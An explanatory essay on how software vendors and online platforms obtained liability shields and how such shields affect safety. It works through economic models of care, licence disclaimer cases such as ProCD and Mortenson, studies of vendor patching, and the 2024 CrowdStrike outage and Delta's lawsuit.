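# Liability Shields for Software and Online Platforms: How Industry Obtained Them and What They Did to Safety

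## What liability shields are and how they could change care

A liability shield is any rule or contract term that reduces what a firm must pay for harm it causes or enables. Software vendors write such terms into their licences. Online platforms obtained their shields from American courts and Congress, most famously through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2025 and 2026, legislators also proposed shields for AI developers.

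Defenders of these protections argue that lawsuits would otherwise overwhelm young industries. Critics answer that a firm that never pays for harm has little reason to prevent it. Their claim is about care, which means whatever a firm does to prevent harm, such as testing, patching, monitoring and removing dangerous material. The critics are sometimes right, but basic economics shows why logic alone isn't enough to establish their claim.

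### Claims and shields

Suppose a company sells a door lock that opens by phone, and a burglar gets in through a flaw in the app. The lock's owner might sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the owner must prove that a reasonable company would have caught the flaw and that this company's failure to catch it led to the burglary. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care, so the owner doesn't have to prove that a reasonable company would have caught the flaw.

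Negligence is the usual rule for accidents. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Product liability, the law of harm from defective goods, combines the two rules. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes its three branches: a seller may have to pay for harm if a unit was made incorrectly, if a safer design was available at reasonable cost, or if the seller failed to give a reasonable warning.

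A contract claim rests on a promise. If the company gave a warranty that the app would keep strangers out and it didn't, the owner can sue without showing carelessness. But the company drafts the promise. Contract matters a great deal for software because customers of a bad program often lose only money, and the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims over purely financial loss.

Shields against these claims come in three kinds. A disclaimer is a contract term in which the seller declines to give a warranty or accept responsibility for loss. It binds people who accepted the contract. A houseguest whose laptop the burglar took never accepted it, so the disclaimer generally doesn't block the guest's claim.

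An immunity bars a claim regardless of how careful the firm was, and it can bar claims by strangers as well as customers. A judge can often dismiss the case at the start, before anyone has looked at the firm's records. Early dismissal saves a lot of money, but it also means that what the firm knew doesn't come out in the case.

A safe harbor is a shield that a firm earns by meeting stated conditions, such as following a security standard or taking material down on request. It may be an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove. In that case, the firm has to disclose at least enough of its records to show that it complied.

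### How a firm chooses its level of care

Economists usually model liability as a firm's single choice of how much to spend on care, *x*. An accident then happens with probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *h*. Society bears the cost of care plus, on average, *p*(*x*)*h* of harm, so the best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The firm minimises its own costs, which may differ from that sum.

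Take a harm of $1,000,000 and four possible levels of care:

| Spending on care | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| $40,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $110,000 |

Society does best when the firm spends $40,000 on care. Raising spending from $20,000 to $40,000 prevents $40,000 of expected harm for an extra $20,000. Spending another $60,000, for a total of $100,000, prevents only $10,000 more. Accidents still happen at the best level of care, so an accident alone doesn't prove that a firm was careless.

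Under strict liability, the firm pays for both the care and the harm, so its total bill is the figure in the last column, and it chooses to spend $40,000 on care. Negligence leads to the same choice. If courts treat the $40,000 measures as reasonable care, a firm that takes them pays $40,000 and owes victims nothing, while a firm that stops at $20,000 can expect to pay $80,000 in all. According to Shavell, J. P. Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care. Under negligence, though, this result depends on courts knowing the right level and being able to see what the firm did.

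The two rules do differ in how much risky business a firm takes on. Under negligence, a careful firm does not pay for the remaining $20,000 of expected harm, which falls on its victims. Suppose the product is worth $50,000 to the firm before these costs, and worth nothing extra to anyone else. The firm would launch it under negligence, because care costs only $40,000, but not under strict liability, because care and harm together cost $60,000. So even without a shield, negligence law leaves victims to bear some of the harm.

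A company with immunity pays for care but not for the harm it causes, so it minimizes its costs by taking no care. Expected harm then rises from $20,000 to $100,000. A disclaimer has the same effect for the harms it covers.

A safe harbor's effect on care depends on the conditions for protection. Suppose a firm must take the $40,000 measures to qualify. It can spend $40,000 and be safe from suit, or do less and face total costs of $80,000 or more, so it complies and care is good. If the $20,000 measures are enough to qualify, the firm stops there. Spending another $20,000 would prevent $40,000 of harm, but none of that saving would go to the firm. Whether a legislature should want this weaker safe harbor depends on what it replaces, because it triples expected harm from $20,000 to $60,000 if the alternative is full liability, but cuts it from $100,000 to $60,000 if the alternative is immunity.

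Finally, suppose the firm can earn protection with a $5,000 document that has no effect on risk, such as a written safety policy that no one follows. The firm buys the document, expected harm stays at $100,000, and society is $5,000 worse off than under plain immunity. A safe harbor with this condition is in effect an immunity that firms pay for.

There is a little evidence from medicine that the legal standard affects the quality of care. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, used hospital discharge records to study what happened when states changed the standard that courts applied to doctors. Treatment seemed to improve where the new standard demanded more of doctors, but the study found no sign that treatment got worse where the new standard demanded less. The simple model predicts that quality would rise or fall with the standard, so something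 other than liability probably kept it from falling.

### Customers, regulators and insurers

So far, the example has treated lawsuits as the firm's only reason to take care, but accidents can also drive customers away. If the firm has immunity but loses business worth 70% of the harm, doing nothing costs it $70,000. Counting both the measures and the lost business, its total cost is $62,000 with the $20,000 measures, $54,000 with the $40,000 measures, and $107,000 with the $100,000 measures. The firm chooses the $40,000 measures, just as it would under full liability, so immunity does not change safety in this example.

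At 30% the four bills are $30,000, $38,000, $46,000 and $103,000, so the firm spends nothing on care. With these numbers, the firm switches from no care to the best level at exactly 50%. The effect of a shield is therefore an empirical question, because two firms at 45% and 55% might look much alike from the outside, yet under the same immunity the first would take no care and the second would take the best level.

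Customers can punish a firm severely when they believe its product is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell collect examples of this. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after one person died and sixty others fell ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault.

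But buyers often don't hear about the harm. Polinsky and Shavell concede that the market response weakens when harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Much of the harm from software fits that description. For example, people whose passwords are stolen may not know which company lost them. Lefouili and Madio (2022) explain in *The economics of platform liability* that if buyers can't observe a firm's care, their demand depends on how much care they guess it takes. Taking more care then gains the firm no sales, so without liability it takes the minimum.

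The market does even less for people who never bought anything. The victim of a faked sex video may not use the site that spreads it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, call such people involuntary bystanders and think the case for holding platforms liable is strongest when they are the ones harmed. They add that a platform can profit from the users who do the damage, since those users see advertisements and their provocations keep others watching. Polinsky and Shavell, who doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many goods, agree that the argument for liability is stronger when the victim is not a customer.

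Regulation can also substitute for liability. If an agency must approve a drug before sale, a shield against later lawsuits may change little. Spier and Van Loo point out that platforms have no strong safety regulator of that kind. Regulators can also fail, which *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) attributes to their lack of knowledge. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a guard that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. Buyers who don't understand its value won't pay for it, and a regulator may overlook it for the same reason. Fear of a lawsuit might still persuade the manufacturer to fit one, though Polinsky and Shavell note that a court might not see its value either.

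The pressure that insurance puts on a firm to take care depends largely on liability. An insurer that can inspect the firm in the example would charge about $20,000 for coverage if the firm had taken the $40,000 measures and about $100,000 if it had done nothing. The premium then gives the firm the same reason for care as the lawsuit would. An insurer that cannot inspect the firm cannot set prices this way, and coverage weakens the incentive, as Shavell explains. In both cases, the firm buys liability insurance because someone can sue it, so immunity removes this pressure along with the lawsuits. Some pressure might survive through the customers' own insurers, if they ask which products their clients use.

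### The arguments for and against shields

The strongest argument for shields is the cost of litigation. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar a victim of a product accident receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. The firm whose lost business equals 70% of the harm would take the $40,000 measures with or without liability, so strict liability would prevent no accidents. It would transfer an expected $20,000 to victims each time, and the two sides would spend more than $20,000 on legal expenses to do it. That would be a waste as safety policy, though victims without insurance might still value the money.

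Another argument is that liability discourages innovation. A firm pays for the harm a new product does but receives only part of the benefit, so it may abandon worthwhile products. The Cato Institute's *Does product liability make us safer* also argues that if courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, liability will hold back new products that are safer than existing ones.

The evidence on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. In one study that Spier and Van Loo review, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers' research spending rose with liability at low and moderate levels but fell when liability was very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found fewer new medical device patents where states had capped damages for pain and suffering, perhaps because the threat of suits had been creating demand for safer devices. They later linked lawsuits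 over medical implants to less patenting further down the supply chain. Spier and Van Loo conclude that liability may well encourage innovation on balance. That seems a fair reading for medical devices, but they are very different from websites.

A particular worry with platforms is that liability will lead them to delete too much. Spier and Van Loo, who favour more liability, give an example in which a piece of content does 40 of harm to others, gives users 15 of benefit, and earns the platform 30. The content is worth hosting because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. But a platform that must pay for the whole harm loses 10 by hosting it, so it takes the content down. Spier and Van Loo propose setting damages at 25, the harm minus the users' benefit, so that the platform leaves it up. This works in theory, but it requires a court to put a monetary value on users' enjoyment of the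 content.

If judges or juries make mistakes about what counts as reasonable care, firms may overspend on precautions to avoid being found liable. In the worked example, a strictly liable firm would move up to the $100,000 measures only if it expected to pay more than six times the actual harm, though the numbers are invented and shouldn't be given much weight. A firm might also withdraw the product for fear of verdicts. Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability assumes that courts apply the law correctly, so it doesn't rely on this argument.

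The main objection to a shield is that it leaves losses with people who often could have done nothing to avoid them. The person who directly caused the harm may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The intermediary (the service that carries, hosts or sells what others supply) may then be the only party able to prevent the harm or pay for it. Tort law, the body of law behind negligence claims, sometimes holds intermediaries liable for that reason. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Law & Economics of Online Intermediary Liability* (2021) describes the near-complete immunity of Section 230 as a departure from tort law's usual approach.

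Lawsuits also reveal information. Victims know about harms that officials have not noticed, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that publicity from a case can alert both customers and regulators. A shield may therefore weaken the pressure from customers and regulators that is supposed to replace liability.

The Center wants reformers to weigh the harm that immunity leaves undeterred against the drawbacks of narrowing it: more litigation, more moderation, fewer services, fewer startups and some loss of lawful speech. It says few proposals have done this rigorously. The same criticism applies to defenders of shields, because evidence that liability is expensive does not show that companies would take as much care without it.

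### Measuring care and finding its cause

Researchers can measure a firm's care directly by how much it tests before release, how many days it takes to fix a flaw after learning of it, or what share of dangerous listings it removes. Firms tend not to disclose this information, so researchers often count injuries, crashes or breaches instead.

Those counts can be very misleading. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which exempted makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane reached 18 years of age. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes became less likely to have an accident after the exemption, by about 13.6% according to the passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

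The manufacturers can't have caused this by taking more care, because they had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, as Tabarrok explained in his Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners and pilots changed their behaviour, largely by flying somewhat less and differently. Someone who looked only at the accident figures might have concluded that shields make manufacturers careful. The study did not examine whether manufacturers now design new planes with less care because they know the liability will expire.

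Even a good measure of care can't by itself show that a shield made products unsafe. A firm with a shield may sell unsafe products for other reasons. A firm that loses business worth 70% of the harm it causes takes good care even under immunity, so if such a firm is careless, something other than the shield explains it.

In much of the older evidence, which Polinsky and Shavell summarise, liability increased with no visible gain in safety. Small-aircraft makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, and the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than in earlier years. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988.

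These findings cast doubt on the assumption that lawsuits make products safer. But they mostly come from comparing one period with another, and regulation was changing at the same time. Regulators and customers also watch aircraft, cars and vaccines unusually closely, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge, so liability should add least to safety there.

A better test needs two similar groups, only one of which has the shield. Such natural experiments are rare, but Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found one in the American military. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue, but their family members can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) estimates that the immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5% with no measurable harm to patients, which seems to favour shields.

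But Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states capped damages for pain and suffering. Their working paper used five states that adopted caps (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina), according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. Frakes and Jena had also studied caps and found no decline in quality of care. These serious studies disagree even though they cover a single profession with unusually good records.

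Liability rules may fail to change behaviour partly because people don't know about them. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, notes that doctors tend to understand their legal exposure poorly and respond little to real differences in it. It adds that a review may be biased towards finding no effect if it pools subtle legal changes with other measures of legal pressure. A software company with a legal department presumably knows the terms of its own licence, so the lack of response among doctors may not apply to software companies.

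The effect of a shield is harder to measure for software and platforms. A national statute protects every firm at once, leaving no unprotected group for comparison. Industries tend to ask for shields when lawsuits are mounting, so a before-and-after comparison may reflect the problems that prompted the law. Firms that qualify for a safe harbor may already have been the careful ones. The most useful evidence is likely to come from instances where a court has allowed a claim that other courts would dismiss, or where Congress has withdrawn protection from one kind of conduct and left the rest alone.

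## Software licences that disclaim liability

The software industry's main liability shield is the licence, a contract that comes with almost every program. It sets out what the customer may do with the program and, usually, which losses the vendor won't pay for. Vendors wrote these terms themselves, without needing legislation, and American courts mostly enforced them.

*Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (Scott, 2008) describes a few early attempts by customers to hold vendors liable, all unsuccessful. In one case, in 1979, a federal court in New Jersey refused to recognise a new tort called "computer malpractice".

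### How a claim shrinks

Suppose a wholesaler pays $5,000 for a program that handles its orders. A bug takes the program down for three days, and the wholesaler loses $400,000. The bug injures nobody and damages no property.

The wholesaler might first sue for negligence, but the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, sets out the two reasons courts give for the rule. If the parties are strangers, a firm could otherwise face unlimited liability for a momentary slip. If they have a contract, courts prefer that they agree in advance who bears which risk rather than leave it to a lawsuit. These reasons apply to many products, but a faulty car can also injure someone, and the rule doesn't bar claims for injury. Most software that isn't built into a machine can do only financial harm, so the rule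 gives its makers close to full immunity in tort. For example, customers sued Intel, alleging that its patch for a security flaw in its processors slowed some computers by up to half. The court dismissed their negligence claim under the rule.

States differ on how far the rule goes. Florida's highest court confines it to product liability. When Target's customers sued the retailer over a data breach, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not block the claim at the outset in six of them. A vendor that sells nationwide would therefore be unwise to rely on the rule alone.

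The wholesaler's next option is a warranty claim. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law of sales that nearly every American state has adopted, a merchant's sale carries an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The Code lets the seller disclaim this warranty if the disclaimer is conspicuous, which is why software licences contain blocks of capital letters.

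Express warranties are harder for vendors to escape, but vendors try to disclaim these too. Hillman and Barakat, in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, found that nearly all the vendors they sampled made promises about quality on their websites and then disclaimed them in their licences, which may leave the buyer with little or nothing. Musser quotes Scott's finding that no reported decision had unequivocally held a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

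Even when a claim survives, the licence commonly limits what the customer can recover. It excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a failure, such as lost sales, and caps all other damages at the price of the program. The wholesaler would recover at most $5,000 of its $400,000 loss, or 1.25%, and would spend more than that on a lawyer. The risk of being sued therefore gives this vendor almost no reason to take care.

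People physically injured by software have done better in court. According to Musser, courts have let claims go ahead over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that stalled a truck in an open intersection. In a third case, a baby monitor's alarm failed and a child died. The family lost because their expert evidence was inadequate, but the court accepted that a better-supported claim could succeed. The economic loss rule doesn't apply to injuries, and the victim often never agreed to the licence. The Commercial Code also presumes that limits on damages for personal injury from consumer goods are unconscionable (too unfair for a court to enforce).

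Regulators also have some power over financial harm. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have penalised companies for poor security, though Musser notes that these cases are sporadic and do nothing to compensate the people who lost money.

### Terms inside the box

A licence binds only customers who agree to it, and someone who buys boxed software in a shop hasn't seen the licence inside. For a while, courts treated this as a serious problem. In Step-Saver (1991), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer printed on a software package because the buyer had already made its contract by telephone and nobody had mentioned the disclaimer.

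The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, shifted the law in vendors' favour with *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case that had nothing to do with defects. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold to the public for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and resold the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. A notice on the box mentioned the licence, but the terms were in the manual and on the screen.

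The court held that Zeidenberg had accepted the licence by using the program after having a chance to read it. The judges reasoned that a seller may decide how a buyer accepts an offer, and that people often pay before they see detailed terms, as they do with insurance and airline tickets. They thought the practice could benefit both buyers and sellers if the box carried a notice and the buyer could return the program for a refund. They added that without enforceable licences every vendor would owe a broad warranty and consequential damages, which would drive prices "through the ceiling", and that a buyer who disliked one vendor's terms could go to a rival. The industry soon sought a statute, UCITA, to remove any doubt about the rule.

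The Supreme Court of Washington applied this reasoning to an expensive defect in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson, a national construction contractor, used a Timberline program to prepare bids. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a new version through a dealer, using a purchase order that did not mention a licence. The disks came with a licence that excluded lost profits and consequential damages and limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee.

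That December, Mortenson used the program to bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program showed the same error message 19 times in one day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then found that the bid was about $1.95 million too low.

An internal Timberline memo emerged after Mortenson sued. In it, staff wrote in May 1993, seven weeks before Mortenson's order, that they had found a bug in the program. They thought it minor because it appeared only when four unusual conditions coincided. Other customers had run into it, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Its lead programmer later accepted that recreating those four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

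The court still ruled against Mortenson. It held that the licence was part of the contract even if nobody at Mortenson had read it, because using the program counted as agreement. Mortenson had bought licensed software from Timberline for years, and such licences were standard in the industry. The court also held that the cap was not unconscionable. It judged the bargain as it stood when the parties made it, so a hidden defect found later didn't count, especially in an innovative product such as software. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had filed a brief in the case.

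Justice Sanders dissented. He argued that Mortenson made an offer with its purchase order and the dealer accepted it by signing, which completed the contract before any licence arrived. The licence was then only a proposal to change the deal, and the court should have asked whether Mortenson ever agreed to it. This seems the better argument under ordinary contract law, but it would have gained buyers little in the long run, because a vendor that lost on this ground could mention the licence on the order form.

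The case also shows how a liability cap might make a firm less careful. Timberline had a newer version, and sending it to every customer would presumably have cost very little compared with $1.95 million. But Timberline stood to lose no more than the licence fee if a customer's bid went wrong, so it had little financial reason to send it. However, Timberline's staff seem to have thought the bug trivial, so the firm might have misjudged the risk even without the cap.

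There is also an argument for the liability cap. Mortenson's estimators knew how much money depended on the bid and saw the error messages, while Timberline knew about neither. If vendors had to cover such losses, they would have to charge builders of garden sheds for the risk of a hospital contractor's mistake, and contractors would have less reason to check their own figures.

### Whether competition improves the terms

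The judges in ProCD expected competition to protect buyers. Marotta-Wurgler (2007), in *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, recorded the terms of 647 software licences from a variety of markets and found that vendors frequently disclaimed warranties or limited their liability. A companion study, *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, found that the terms were no better where vendors faced more competition. Prices responded strongly to market concentration and the vendor's market share, but licence terms did not.

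This result is hard to reconcile with the court's view, or with the claim by some critics that monopolies cause one-sided licences. One possible explanation is that disclaimers suit everyone, because buyers prefer a cheaper program to a warranty. Another is that buyers never read the licence, so a vendor gains no sales by improving it.

Software buyers rarely read the licence. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* cites a study by Yannis Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence, and most of those closed it too soon to have read much. Making the terms more prominent barely helps. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed the browsing of 47,399 households across 81 online software shops and found that asking buyers to click "I agree" beside a link to the terms raised readership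 by only 0.36% compared with not showing them a prominent link.

Sellers materially changed 39% of 264 consumer software licences between 2003 and 2010. Over that period, the average licence became more favourable to the seller and several hundred words longer.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that buyers weigh disclaimers against price. It doesn't quite rule out the first explanation, since buyers might skip the licence because they correctly expect a standard disclaimer and don't mind it. But ProCD's argument depends on some buyers comparing terms and switching vendors, and there seem to be almost none who do. Business customers have lawyers to read the licences, but Musser thinks even well-resourced ones have little hope of negotiating better protection.

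### The care vendors took

A buyer who ignores the licence may still care a great deal about whether the program works. Because there are no unshielded vendors for comparison, researchers have studied how vendors handle flaws by watching what happens when a flaw becomes public.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) studied how long vendors took to release a patch, or correction, for a security flaw. Much of their data came from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws, alerts the vendor and later publishes them. Publishing a flaw raised the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

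Vendors were no more liable after publication than before it, so something other than the courts must have made them patch faster. Attackers read the published notices too, which makes a patch more urgent, so even a vendor that cared only about its customers would speed up. The faster patching therefore doesn't show that vendors had been delaying. The study also measures how quickly vendors repaired finished products, not how hard they had tried to avoid the flaws.

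Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007) found that a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% of their value on average when newspapers or industry bodies reported a flaw in its software. The loss was larger for small vendors, in competitive markets, for severe flaws, and when the vendor had no patch ready.

For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6% loss is $60 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. Whether that is enough of an incentive depends on how much the flaw harms customers, which the study didn't measure. If the flaw costs customers $80 million, the vendor loses most of what full liability would make it pay, but if it costs them $2 billion, the vendor loses only 3% of that amount. The finding about competition is also discouraging, because the most widely used programs often have the fewest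 rivals. Scott reports that versions of Windows held about 95% of the operating-system market in early 2006.

Yet Microsoft is also the best-known example of a vendor that became more careful without a court forcing it to. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in its web server. Gartner, a technology research firm, advised businesses hit by both worms to look into alternatives to the server. In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all staff that security should come before new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows code for about two months while it trained thousands of engineers and had them search the existing code for flaws. By 2004 it had made a set of security steps compulsory for its main products. It later reported fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 than for Windows 2000 over the same length of time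 after release.

A large vendor with a strong liability shield and few rivals became considerably more careful. Fear of losing business customers seems to have been the main reason, but fear of future liability may have helped. Earlier in the month of the Gates memo, a panel of the US National Academies had suggested that policymakers consider making vendors more liable for security breaches. The change came only after years of damage. A vendor under full liability might have acted sooner, but there was no such vendor to compare it with.

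### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that when it crashes, the whole computer usually crashes too. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a routine update that made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information where the program supplied only 20, and Falcon crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers went down. Musser puts the total losses at about $10 billion.

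CrowdStrike could easily have caught the fault in its update, but it sent the update to everybody at once. Musser cites the security researchers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, who wrote that the failure wouldn't have been major if the company had started with 1% of users, then gone to 10%, then to the rest.

A firm may skip such a cheap precaution because it bears only a small part of the harm from an outage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staging updates costs $10 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion outage. That saves society an expected $100 million a year. A vendor that expects to lose business worth 5% of the harm saves only $5 million, so it doesn't stage its updates. It would stage them if it bore more than 10% of the harm. CrowdStrike may instead have thought that its checks were good enough. Staging also reduces safety in one way, because the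 updates carry information about new attacks and some customers would get it later.

CrowdStrike lost some business after the outage, but it reported keeping about 97% of its existing subscription business in the months that followed. It also began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It made these improvements before any court had ordered it to pay, though by late October it was facing a very large lawsuit.

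Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, brought that suit. Gizmodo reports that Delta put its loss at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings. Because of the contract and the economic loss rule, Delta couldn't just allege ordinary carelessness. It alleged gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care, and which Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing or a staged rollout.

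On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court allowed much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to go ahead (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She pointed to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass (unauthorised access to its machines), although CrowdStrike says the subscription agreement authorised the updates.

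Press accounts disagree about the rest of the ruling. ch-aviation reported that every claim survived except two that Delta had withdrawn. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge threw out claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. The ruling, the latest reported decision in the suit, is weak evidence of who will win, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a suit at that stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed.

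Even if Delta wins, it might not recover much. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects Georgia law to limit the damages to a few million dollars at worst, according to the news site 2LT. That would be around 1% of Delta's loss, similar to the wholesaler's share of its $400,000. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts cap or exclude damages of this kind, so a customer can win in court and still pay its lawyers more than it recovers. If a court finds gross negligence and sets the cap aside, Delta's case will show that a vendor can lose this protection, but only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

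Delta's own responsibility for the loss is also disputed. No other American airline suffered nearly as badly. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta's outdated systems and say it turned down offers of help, and CrowdStrike has filed its own suit on that basis. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported that the US government also looked into Delta's handling of the disruption before ending the inquiry.

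United Airlines turned to its insurers instead. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reported that seven had paid and that United was suing the eighth, Homesite, over its $5 million share. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports the insurer's defence that third parties have already compensated United in full.

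Insurance of this kind spreads the loss without putting much pressure on the vendor. An insurer that pays a customer can usually take over the customer's claim, but that claim is still subject to the same licence and cap.

### Exploitable flaws or all flaws

Most proposals to make software vendors liable would not have covered the CrowdStrike outage. They deal with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. CrowdStrike's error was an ordinary bug, and no attacker was involved.

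Musser thinks this is a serious mistake and compares the outage with NotPetya, a Russian state-sponsored attack in 2017 that also caused about $10 billion in damage. The attackers hid destructive code in accounting software from Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company. Commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners, while Linkos almost certainly couldn't have kept such capable attackers out. Yet the usual proposal would expose a company like Linkos, but not CrowdStrike, to lawsuits.

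The two kinds of flaw are also hard to tell apart. A bug may become a vulnerability only on certain computers, or only once someone works out how to exploit it. If a few strips of tape on a stop sign fool a self-driving car, it isn't clear whether that counts as hacking the car.

The most practical objection is that liability for unpatched flaws would encourage rushed updates like the one that brought down Delta's computers. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, proposed making vendors liable for vulnerabilities that they failed to patch within ninety days of learning about them. On day 89, a vendor might have a patch that it has barely tested. Leaving the flaw open for another month would cause an expected $1 million of harm through hacking, while releasing the patch now would cause an expected $3 million through crashes. The vendor would be liable only for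 the hacking, so it would release the patch.

Defenders of the narrower rule can reasonably reply that the Commission and the White House took up software liability largely for reasons of national security, and that foreign spies need a vulnerability to get in. Musser accepts that leaks of private data also come mostly from vulnerabilities. Above all, a duty to prevent every harmful bug could ruin a company, because every copy of a program has the same flaw and all the customers suffer at once. CrowdStrike's revenue was about $3 billion in the financial year before the outage, so paying for the whole $10 billion would have taken more than three years' revenue. A firm in that position is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages, so liability beyond the point of bankruptcy doesn't make it more careful.

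A cap on damages can still leave a vendor owing many times its annual revenue if it applies to each lawsuit separately. The Commission would have limited recovery to 15% of the vendor's annual revenue, apparently for each lawsuit. Musser applies this limit to SolarWinds, a network-software company that hackers used in 2020 to reach its customers, who included 425 of the 500 largest American companies. If each of those 425 had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed almost 64 times its annual revenue.

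Musser would instead let only customers with a contract, or something very close to one, sue. The model is professional malpractice law, which already lets clients sue for purely financial loss because they can't judge the quality of the work themselves. A court would ask whether the developer had tested and secured the program as a competent professional would. Under this rule, Delta could sue CrowdStrike, but Delta's stranded passengers could not.

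This fits the problem better than the vulnerability rule does, because it depends on the vendor's care and treats bugs and vulnerabilities alike. It only partly prevents ruinous liability, as Musser concedes, since a vendor may have millions of direct customers. Delta was just one of CrowdStrike's customers, and its claimed loss, after fuel savings, was about a sixth of CrowdStrike's yearly revenue. A cap on a vendor's total liability for any one failure would probably still be necessary. By the earlier arithmetic, the cap could be well below the full harm and still make a cheap precaution worth taking.

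The proposal would also spare open-source developers, who publish code that anyone may use for free, normally under a licence that disclaims all liability. Their mistakes can have serious consequences. In 2021 researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that as many as 93% of cloud servers used, and one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Even so, hardly anyone wants to make these developers liable for honest mistakes. Musser cites an Atlantic Council survey of 123 articles on software liability, none of which supported doing so. Many of the developers are volunteers who earn nothing from their code and might well stop publishing it if they were liable. A company that builds free code into a product it sells is better placed to check the code and pay for failures.

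### Attempts to reverse the position

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law making vendors liable for insecure software. The law would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, but would exempt open-source developers. It would also offer a safe harbor to companies that develop software securely. Several states had already tried similar safe harbors for data breaches.

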